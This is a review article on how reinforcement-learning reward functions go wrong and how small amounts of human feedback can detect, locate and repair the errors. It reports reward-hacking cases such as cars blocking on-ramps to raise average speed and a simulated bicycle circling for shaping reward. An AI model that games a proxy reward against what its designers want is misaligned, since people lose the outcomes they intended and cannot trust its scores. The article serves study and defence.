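# Identifying errors in a reward function from a small amount of human feedback

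## What it means for a reward function to be wrong, and how behaviour shows it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each thing the agent does. Reward functions are hard to get right. Designers leave out things they care about, or fail to foresee which behaviour will earn the most reward, and an agent that learns well then does something nobody wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers and receive the average speed of all vehicles as their reward. The self-driving cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

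Since 2017, researchers have built methods that find errors in a reward function by asking people about the agent's behaviour. A person may say which of two recorded runs is better, demonstrate the task, correct a run, or point to the moment where it went wrong. Every answer takes somebody's time, so much of the research is about finding errors with few answers.

### States, policies and returns

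At each step the agent is in some state (the position and speed of every car, say), takes an action (brake, accelerate) and arrives in a new state, partly by chance. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. One recorded run of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards,

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

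where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the policy and the surroundings may both involve chance, the same policy can produce many trajectories. Researchers therefore score a policy π by its expected return, J(π), and an optimal policy is one with the highest J.

A reward function ranks behaviours by their expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, a car that stays parked 0, and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above the parked car. Most people would disagree with that ranking, and would presumably want a larger penalty for the crash. If a crash has a return of −100, the reckless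 car's expected return falls to −1 and the parked car ranks higher. Both versions rank a safe trip first, staying parked second and a crash last, so the order of these three outcomes alone cannot show whether the crash penalty is large enough.

The true reward is the function that expresses what the person wants. Usually nobody can write it down or observe it. The proxy reward is the function the agent receives, whether written by hand or learned from data. In the traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as people drive as they normally do.

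### When a difference is an error

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define a misspecified proxy by its consequences. Take the policy that is optimal under the proxy and the policy that is optimal under the true reward, and score both by the true reward. The proxy is misspecified if

J_true(π_proxy) < J_true(π_true),

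that is, if perfect pursuit of the proxy earns less of what the person wants than the person could have had.

Suppose a car can take one of three routes. Routes A, B and C have proxy returns of 10, 6 and 3, and true returns of 2, 5 and 4. An agent that maximises the proxy takes A and earns a true return of 2, when B would have earned 5, so the proxy is misspecified. All three proxy returns are wrong, but only the error for A makes the agent choose the wrong route. If A's proxy return were lowered from 10 to 5, the agent would take B, and the proxy would be correctly specified even though all three returns would still be wrong. Misspecification also depends on the environment. If route A were closed, the agent would take B under the original proxy, which would then be correctly specified.

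Some changes to a reward function don't alter the best policy in any environment. One is multiplying the reward by a positive constant (20, 12 and 6 lead to the same choice as 10, 6 and 3). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found another, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, each step subtracts for leaving a state what the previous step added for arriving there. In an endless run, or one that finishes in a state of potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. If the starting state has a potential of 3, the routes' totals drop to 7, 3 and 0, and the agent still takes A. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation may change the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

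Designers add shaping terms to a reward function to signal to a learning agent that it is making progress. Shaping terms that are not differences of potentials can do harm. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal and did not penalise moving away. If the shaping term had been a difference of potentials, the bicycle would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding back, so a full circle would have earned no net shaping reward, ignoring discounting.

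Muslimani and colleagues proved, however, that shaping preserves the order of distributions over trajectories exactly when they have the same distribution of starting states. A harmless shaping term can therefore reverse the ranking of two runs that start in different states. Equivalence in one environment also need not carry over to another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that two reward functions that cannot be distinguished using many kinds of data from the training environment can differ almost arbitrarily once the dynamics change, at least where the reward depends on the state that follows an action.

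The definition of misspecification assumes an agent that finds the optimum, but real agents learn in small steps from a starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward errors affect this process in policy gradient methods, which shift probability towards outputs that score above the current average. An error is generally benign if the wrong reward is below the average score at the start, or if the starting policy almost never produces the affected output. An error can even help, because an output of middling true quality can attract probability and stall learning for a very long time, and a proxy that undervalues that output keeps the agent from getting stuck on it. The proofs cover a simplified setting with a single input and exact gradients. In experiments with language models, accuracy measures that weighted errors by their harmfulness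 usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. One therefore cannot judge how serious an error is from the reward function alone, and a search for errors does best to focus on outputs the agent is likely to produce as it learns.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Loosely, reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward and low on the true reward. Researchers use two definitions that are meant to be exact, and these disagree about many cases.

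Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change in behaviour improves one reward and worsens the other, as switching between routes A and B does. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, they are unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not. Small differences in value can also matter. A proxy worth 1 for every room is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when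 they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

That last proxy is hackable without being misspecified, because under both reward functions the best policy is to clean the whole house. Skalse and colleagues defined hackability this broadly because training often stops short of the optimum, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through. They wanted a condition under which improving the proxy return could never lower the true return.

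Almost no two reward functions meet that condition. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. A blog post by Skalse, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a short argument for agents that can remember their past. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same expected return. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return rises smoothly from lowest to highest under either reward. For any policy π, one weight, α, therefore matches its return under the first reward, and one weight, β, matches it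 under the second. If α and β differed, a weight halfway between them would give a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

Suppose the robot can also clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores this policy 0.9, lower than the 1 it gives to cleaning the attic alone, while the true reward scores it 1.9 against 1. Adding this one policy is enough to make the previously safe proxy hackable, because the proxy and the true reward now rank two policies in opposite orders. Skalse acknowledges in the post that this notion of unhackability is strong and that weaker ones may suffice in practice.

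Laidlaw and colleagues think it too strict to be useful, since nearly every proxy fails it. They also want to exclude reward functions that were never reasonable stand-ins. An agent that maximises the exact negative of the true reward will do terribly, but it would be odd to say that it had hacked anything. Their definition starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving (they call it the base policy). A function counts as a proxy if its values correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy:

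J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref).

In the blocked on-ramp example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers, who hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp. The correlation breaks down once the agent reaches situations that human drivers do not create. Laidlaw and colleagues use a training penalty based on this observation to keep the agent close to the reference policy.

In the route example, suppose each route is a single action and the reference driver takes B half the time and C half the time. Of those two routes, the one with the higher proxy return also has the higher true return, so the correlation is perfect. The reference driver's true return averages 4.5, while the optimiser takes A and gets only 2, so this counts as reward hacking. If the reference driver instead chooses evenly among all three routes, the correlation is about −0.7. The function then no longer qualifies as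 a proxy, so there is no reward hacking, even though the optimiser still takes A.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that whoever applies the definition can choose the reference policy. That policy may be rather good, and a single threshold cannot separate a policy that falls just short of it from one that falls disastrously short. They also object to hackability, because it leaves open whether the resulting policy does any harm, and to comparisons with the optimum, because a policy can be far from optimal and still beneficial. They propose comparing a policy's value with the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. If staying at home is worth 0, then even route A, at 2, is better than no trip.

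The three definitions are nested. A proxy that is hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues is always misspecified, because no reference policy outperforms the truly optimal one. A misspecified proxy is, ignoring ties, always hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Neither converse holds. Misspecification is the natural target for methods that try to recover the best behaviour, while comparison with a reference policy is a better guide to whether an agent has made things worse.

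### What a comparison can reveal

Since nobody can observe the true reward, evidence about it has to come from people's answers, and people are not perfectly consistent. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two items that dates from 1952. Applied to trajectories, it makes the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ depend only on the difference between their true returns:

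P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large difference into near certainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model to learn rewards from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as a useful approximation.

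The three routes allow three comparisons.

| Comparison | Better under the proxy | Better under the true reward | Chance that a person picks the truly better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | A | B | σ(5 − 2) ≈ 95% |
| A with C | A | C | σ(4 − 2) ≈ 88% |
| B with C | B | B | σ(5 − 4) ≈ 73% |

The error shows up only when the person compares A with B or C. The proxy and the person agree about B and C, so repeating that comparison doesn't help. Because the optimiser takes route A, it is useful to show the person the agent's own behaviour alongside an alternative. One time in twenty, though, the person prefers A to B, which makes the proxy look correct. If three people answer independently, the majority is right more than 99% of the time, but this requires three times as much feedback.

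These percentages are accurate only if the model is. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to adjust it, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the choice is easy. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With that adjustment, the 95% becomes about 91%, and no gap in return can raise it above 95%. The scale of the rewards also affects these percentages, though it did not affect the choice of route. If the true returns are divided by ten, the best route is the same, but the model now predicts that people prefer B to A only 57% of the time. Many papers therefore multiply the returns by a rationality parameter β, which is high for a careful judge and zero for one who guesses.

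Perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order of the trajectories, and the reckless driver example above shows that order is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. If people err more often on close calls, as the model assumes, the frequency of their errors also reveals how close the calls were. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of this kind contain strictly more information about the reward than noiseless ones. The proof requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly, so it is of little help to someone with fifty answers.

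People also may not judge by summed reward at all. Two clips can earn the same total while one ends beside the goal and the other in a dead end, and most viewers would not call them equal. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions, and found that this described human preferences better than summed reward. Their follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what goes wrong when a program treats preferences based on regret as if they were based on summed reward. Partly for this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask about whole trajectories instead of clips. When chance plays no part, two complete runs from the same start differ by the same amount in regret as in return, so the two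 accounts of human judgement agree.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

A person's preference for B over A shows that the proxy is wrong, but not which part of it is wrong. Suppose A's proxy return of 10 consists of 3 for a stretch of main road and 7 for a short cut across a school playground, and that the playground's true value is −1. Detecting the error means establishing that the proxy leads to the wrong route, which one or a few comparisons can do. Some methods report only whether there is an error, while Muslimani and colleagues measure how closely a reward function agrees with a person's rankings. Locating the error means finding out that the proxy's value for the playground is wrong and its value for the main road is right. A comparison of whole routes doesn't show this directly, because it concerns only their total returns.

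Repairing a reward function means changing the proxy so that the agent behaves well, which can be done without locating the error. Lowering the playground's reward by 8 corrects the error. Raising B's return by 5 also satisfies the person's answer and makes the agent take B, but it still rewards crossing playgrounds on all other journeys. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, r = r_proxy + g, and learn g from comparisons, with a bias towards lowering what the proxy overrates. In these terms, locating an error means knowing where g has to differ from zero. The repair need not recover the true reward. If the playground's reward is lowered by 5 instead of 8, A's return is 5 when it should be 2, but the agent still takes B.

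Comparisons are one of several kinds of feedback people can give. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice*, treat every kind as a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a trajectory, and the probability that the person picks it grows with the exponential of β times that trajectory's return. The kinds of feedback then differ mainly in the set of options.

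- In a comparison the person chooses between two trajectories, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.
- In a demonstration the person performs the task, and so picks one trajectory out of all the possible ones.
- In a correction the person alters part of what the agent did, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) interprets as a local comparison between the improved run and the original.
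- With a marked mistake the person points to the step or stretch of a trajectory where the behaviour went wrong, and may add a reason.

Switching a robot off mid-run fits the same scheme, because the person chooses the halted trajectory over the one the robot would have completed. Like a marked mistake, the shutdown has a time attached, but the person may have acted some seconds after the error, or before it if they saw where the robot was heading.

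## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was wanted (from 2017)

Someone who writes a reward function is also choosing from a set of options, and a program can interpret that choice much as it interprets a comparison or a demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where it can. She has maps of dirt and grass in mind, and her reward function produces good behaviour on all of them. Once deployed, the robot comes to a patch of lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it. The reward function is a good proxy for what she wants on the maps she has in mind, but the robot treats it as a complete description of what she wants.

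### From a proxy to a belief about the true reward

Inverse reward design works with linear reward functions. Each trajectory has a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass or on lava, and each reward function has a list of weights w. Multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the return, w·φ. The designer knows the true weights w only implicitly and writes down proxy weights w̃. The method assumes that the designer probably picks a proxy whose behaviour in the training environment scores well under the true reward:

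P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

Here φ(w̃) is the features that an agent pursuing w̃ collects on average in the training environment. The rationality parameter β now measures skill at designing rewards. Because the proxy weights enter the formula only through φ(w̃), two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in training are equally likely, however different their weights.

Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true reward, given the proxy. If P(w) is the belief held beforehand (the prior), the belief afterwards (the posterior) is

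P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v)) over every proxy v that the designer could have written. Suppose β is 1, a training map has a dirt path and a grass path to the target, and half of all possible proxies lead the agent down each path. The designer's proxy leads the agent down the dirt path. Three candidates for the true reward start out equally probable.

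| Candidate true reward | Return of dirt path | Return of grass path | Chance of a proxy that leads to dirt | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt | 5 | 2 | 95% | 64% |
| Prefers grass | 2 | 5 | 5% | 3% |
| Indifferent | 12 | 12 | 50% | 33% |

Without the division by Z, the indifferent candidate would count about 1,100 times as much as the first candidate (e¹² against e⁵) because it gives both paths high rewards, even though the designer's choice doesn't support it.

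Z is very hard to compute. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find how an agent would behave under one possible proxy, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of proxies. The other sums over possible trajectories instead of proxies, which amounts to inferring the reward as if the designer had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times.

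No training path crosses lava, so the lava feature is zero whichever proxy the robot follows. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z, and the belief about it stays the same as the prior. A robot using this posterior has narrowed down how the engineer values grass but has correctly learned nothing about lava, since her tests gave no evidence about it.

### Planning for the worst case

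Uncertainty about lava helps only if it affects what the robot does. A robot that maximises the average reward over its beliefs ignores the uncertainty: if the lava weight might be −9 or +9, the average is zero and lava looks harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and had the robot choose the trajectory that maximises

Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

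so that each state counts at the lowest value that any sampled reward gives it. They also tried taking the minimum once for the whole trajectory. That proved less reliable, probably because a single sampled reward then has to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to every feature can change which plan has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which plan is best on average. For instance, if one action's features are all zeros, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. Of the reference points tested, the average features from training worked best. With that reference point, the robot falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have shown in training.

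The tests took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that the proxy had never needed. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched on every training cell but differed on lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that took the proxy literally. In the second, they also headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

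A harder version had no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers that depended on its terrain, and the proxy came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The results were about as good as in the simple versions. When the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted cells into the three known terrains, every method did much worse, since the classifier could easily mistake some lava cell for the target.

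No designer took part in these experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the simple versions and set the target values themselves in the harder ones. They acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used rewards designed by people. Participants recruited online adjusted the reward weights with sliders. Thirty of them did this for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Each participant wrote one reward function for five environments together and also a separate one for each environment. The program inferred a common reward from the five separate functions by multiplying their likelihoods. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led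 to 69.8% less regret (lost true return) in new environments. It still led to less regret when the program also treated the joint reward function as evidence instead of taking it literally.

This is good evidence that the inference can handle proxies written by real people, but weaker evidence that it can find forgotten requirements, because the participants saw the desired trajectory on screen and only had to find weights that reproduced it. In follow-up studies, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and made little difference when each contained two or all five.

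### Asking about candidate rewards

A single proxy shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who sets up a program to buy flights. She wants cheap ones, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Once she has penalised layovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight. This is the best on offer, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and on another day the program buys her a cheap one.

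The program can solve this by asking Alice about second-best options. It offers her a small set of candidate reward functions, called a query, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. If one candidate leads to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, her choice of the second reveals the missing penalty, even though she would buy neither if she could have the $7 flight. After each answer, the program updates its belief with the inverse reward design formula. Z now takes little computation because it covers only the few candidates in the query.

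The program chooses the query with the largest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between Alice's answer and the true reward:

MI = H(answer | query, earlier answers) − E[H(answer | query, true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the program is about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward, averaged over its current beliefs about that reward. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in Alice's choice.

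Suppose two candidates lead to equally good flights whatever Alice's true reward is. She would choose between them at random, so both terms are one bit, the maximum for two options, and the expected gain is zero. A rule that used only the first term would still rate the question highly. Now suppose the program assigns equal probability to two possible true rewards, and Alice would pick the first candidate 95% of the time under one and 5% of the time under the other. The first term is again one bit, but the second is only 0.29, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits.

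The second term filters out questions that Alice could answer only by guessing, but it relies on the assumed model of her errors. A query can score well because one candidate is much better, even though the two behaviours differ in so many ways that a real person would struggle to judge them.

Mindermann and colleagues designed feature queries to make the judgement easier. The program chooses one or a few weights to leave free and fixes the rest at values it also chooses. The person then sets the free weights, for example with a slider, while watching the effect on behaviour. Because the question is about particular trajectories, Alice doesn't have to work out what a night's sleep is worth to her in general. One such query covers many reward functions at once, which a comparison of two trajectories cannot do.

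The experiments used two small domains. One had 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. In most tests the true reward was one of a million candidates. Identifying it takes about 20 bits, and the answer to a five-option query provides at most 2.3 bits, so even perfect answers could not guarantee success in fewer than nine queries. The researchers allowed 20 queries per run and plotted the regret measured in 100 new environments after each query.

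With a smaller set of 10,000 candidates and random queries, small queries led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries. Large queries did better at first because they quickly identify the best training behaviour, but small ones overtook them by revealing preferences among worse options. Choosing queries by information gain reduced regret well below that of random queries, and the program often recovered the true reward completely. Feature queries worked well with only one free weight.

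In these tests, a program gave all the answers, choosing them at random with exactly the error rates that the inference assumed. The researchers left a study with real designers for future work. The estimate of twenty queries therefore applies to a person who makes errors just as the model predicts.

### Choosing the environment as well

To solve the lava problem, the program has to vary the training environment as well as choose better queries. If a feature never occurs in that environment, the weight a candidate reward function gives it has no effect on behaviour there, so no answer can reveal the correct weight.

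He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used information gain to choose the next environment to show the designer, who then revised the proxy. The designer's task was to write a reward for a simulated car changing lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. The current reward function often failed in the chosen environments, although the program did not search for failures directly. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, which a simple measure of difficulty would have rated as easy. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than showing random environments or the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding or leaving the road, and their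 method produced the fewest.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined several environments with small queries and worst-case planning. The program selects one query for a batch of environments, and the person answers it separately for each environment. In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, active inverse reward design in a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. The batch version identified it after 30 answers with five environments per batch and several queries about each batch. Fifteen answers were enough with more batches and one query for each. With batches of ten environments, one query was enough, which the person answered ten times.

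Liampas also tried asking for one overall answer per batch. The beliefs then failed to settle on any reward function, presumably because a candidate can be best in one environment and worst in another. When new features appeared with each batch, the program needed about 40 answers. Worst-case planning and a related method, which subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average, made behaviour more predictable while beliefs were still uncertain, but considerably reduced the true return. The agent sometimes stayed near its starting point, a fault Liampas calls blindness to success.

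### What the inference takes for granted

All these methods can find only a reward function that is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by the colour values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested such a case with a true reward that depended on products of features. When the program wrongly assumed a weighted sum, its uncertainty became low but its regret was still high. When the candidates included products of features, the program learned the true reward well, even though the queries contained only weighted sums. Low uncertainty after many answers therefore does not prove that the inferred reward is right. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, address an earlier step. They guide non-experts from a task described in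 ordinary language to a suitable set of features, before preference queries determine the weights.

The methods also assume that the designer understands what behavior each candidate reward function would produce. Showing the resulting trajectories helps, and Ratner and colleagues let their participants run the robot after every change, but this requires fast planning and a simulator. A subtler problem is that the formula treats the chosen proxy as better than every other proxy the designer could have written, including ones they never thought of.

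Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem with simulated demonstrations. In one case, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava without reaching the goal, and so it drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward. Such mistakes often did no harm (the median regret was zero for every type tested), but in the worst case the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. With small queries, the program has much less need to guess which options the person considered, because it knows which ones it offered.

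The original method's most serious limitation is that it requires a proxy that already works in training. Take the three routes from the previous section, with true returns of 2, 5 and 4, and suppose the designer overlooked the playground, so that the car took route A in training too. If β is 1 and proxies leading to each route are equally common, the probability of a proxy that leads to A is only 3.5% under the true reward. It is 98% under a reward function that matches the proxy's returns of 10, 6 and 3. The inference therefore favours the wrong reward by 28 to 1 and treats the error as intended. Inverse reward design protects against surprises in new environments, but it can make matters worse when the error already showed in training. The active version handles this case better, because a query with one candidate that leads to A and another that leads to B lets the person choose B.

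### Discounting uncertain rewards

Planning for every candidate is affordable in a grid world, but He and Dragan considered it intractable to run a full reinforcement learning process for each one. One way round the problem is to give up the belief over true rewards and keep only a rough measure of doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this by giving each action a in state s the score

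J(s, a) = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here μ is the average of five separately learned estimates of the action's value, σ_m is the spread of those estimates, and σ_h is the spread among three annotators' ratings of the reward. The settings λ, α and β are fixed (this β is unrelated to rationality). With the values used, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h, so a combined spread of 1 halves the score. Other methods use such disagreement to decide which comparisons to ask for, while here it makes the agent less likely to choose an action.

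In a ten-by-ten grid, the goal gave a reward of 10, and three traps gave 4 per visit under the proxy although they were bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learner visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. On a smaller grid, measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while discounting by both brought them close to zero, which suggests that the discount itself matters.

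Besides avoiding traps, the agent had to reach the goal, and there are signs that it often failed to. On the smaller grid its true return was −4.0, against −19.8 for the standard learner. Each step reduced the return by 0.1 and an episode lasted at most 40 steps, so an agent that wandered until time ran out without reaching the goal would also get −4.0. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

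The three annotators were programs, and one of them gave much noisier ratings on traps than elsewhere, so the traps were singled out as places to distrust by the design of the simulation. Real people might all find a trap equally attractive, in which case σ_h would be zero and the discount would depend only on the value estimates. Collecting ratings would also take a lot of human effort. One rating from each of three people for every action in every cell of the ten-by-ten grid comes to 1,200 answers, compared with the 20 queries that Mindermann and colleagues allowed.

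## Finding errors from demonstrations and corrections (from 2018)

With ratings and queries, people judge behaviour that a program shows them. They can also perform the task themselves, or step in when the agent performs it badly, and their actions may conflict with the proxy reward.

### How a demonstration can contradict a reward function

To test a proxy with a demonstration, one works out the demonstrator's return under the proxy and subtracts it from the best return the proxy allows:

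loss = max_π J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_demo).

If the proxy expresses what the demonstrator wants, and the demonstrator is good at the task, the loss should be close to zero. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of difference in the opposite direction, scoring a robot's policy by a person's reward function. They call the robot ε-value aligned if its policy's expected return from every state is within ε of the best possible.

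The three routes from the earlier example have proxy returns of 10, 6 and 3 and true returns of 2, 5 and 4. A driver who takes route B gives up nothing under the true reward but gives up 4 under the proxy. How strongly her choice counts against the proxy depends on how careful she is. If she chooses by the usual noisy formula with a rationality β of 1, she takes B 71% of the time under the true reward and only 1.8% of the time under the proxy, so a single trip favours the true reward by 39 to 1. If she is careless, with a β of 0.1, she takes B 31% of the time under the proxy, and one trip is only weak evidence.

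More trips along B strengthen the evidence against the proxy. A driver who chooses at random takes B one time in three, and one who favors routes with higher proxy returns takes it less often. If the proxy is right, five trips along B in a row therefore have a probability of at most 0.4%, however careless she is, compared with 17% under the true reward and a β of 1. But if she has never heard of the short cut on route A, she would take B every time even if the proxy were right, because B's proxy return of 6 is more than 3. No number of her trips can rule this out, so a large, steady loss shows only that something is wrong with either the proxy or the assumptions about the demonstrator.

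A small loss is even weaker evidence, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000. As Brown and colleagues point out, every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that function would pass the test with any demonstration. If a skilled driver always takes B, we learn only that B is worth at least as much to her as either A or C. Returns of 2, 5 and 4 for A, B and C fit this, but so do returns of 4, 5 and 2, which would send the car along A, across the playground, whenever B was closed. Demonstrations can show that a proxy is wrong without showing what should replace it. Later, however, the set of all weights consistent with a policy became the basis of short tests for reward functions.

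### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

Sometimes the error comes from what the agent can observe rather than from the reward values. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road, a street with an ambulance looks the same to this agent as a street without one, so it keeps driving in both. Changing the reward for that state to make the agent pull over for ambulances would also make it pull over on streets without one.

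Several real situations can look like the same state to the agent. The researchers call that state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of those situations. Their method predicts where the blind spots are, so that the agent can ask for help there. It learns from corrections, in which an expert stops the agent when it does something unacceptable, and from demonstrations, in which the program records every state where the agent would have acted differently from the expert.

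Both kinds of feedback can be misleading. A state may be a blind spot even if the agent drives acceptably down a hundred streets without ambulances. When the agent would have acted differently from the demonstrator, both actions may have been fine. The program therefore uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 that alternates between estimating the correct label for each state and estimating how often the labels are wrong. A classifier then extends the results to unvisited states. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

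Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The researchers added bad fruit that the agent could not distinguish from good fruit, with a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath. A program that knew the full game acted as the expert. When it objected only to serious mistakes, a classifier trained on corrections had an F1 score of 0.52 on unvisited states, compared with 0.27 for one trained on demonstrations. F1 penalises both missed blind spots and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The expert kept well away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations seldom reached the states where the agent would go wrong, whereas corrections covered the states the agent visited. With a strict expert that accepted only the best action, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well.

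In the other game, FlappyBird, an agent steers a bird between pipes, some of which have a hidden danger. An agent that never asked for help scored −316 with the lenient expert, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned its blind spots from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, which closes 58% of the gap between the other two. The researchers varied the number of labels from run to run but did not say how many were enough. None of the labels came from a person.

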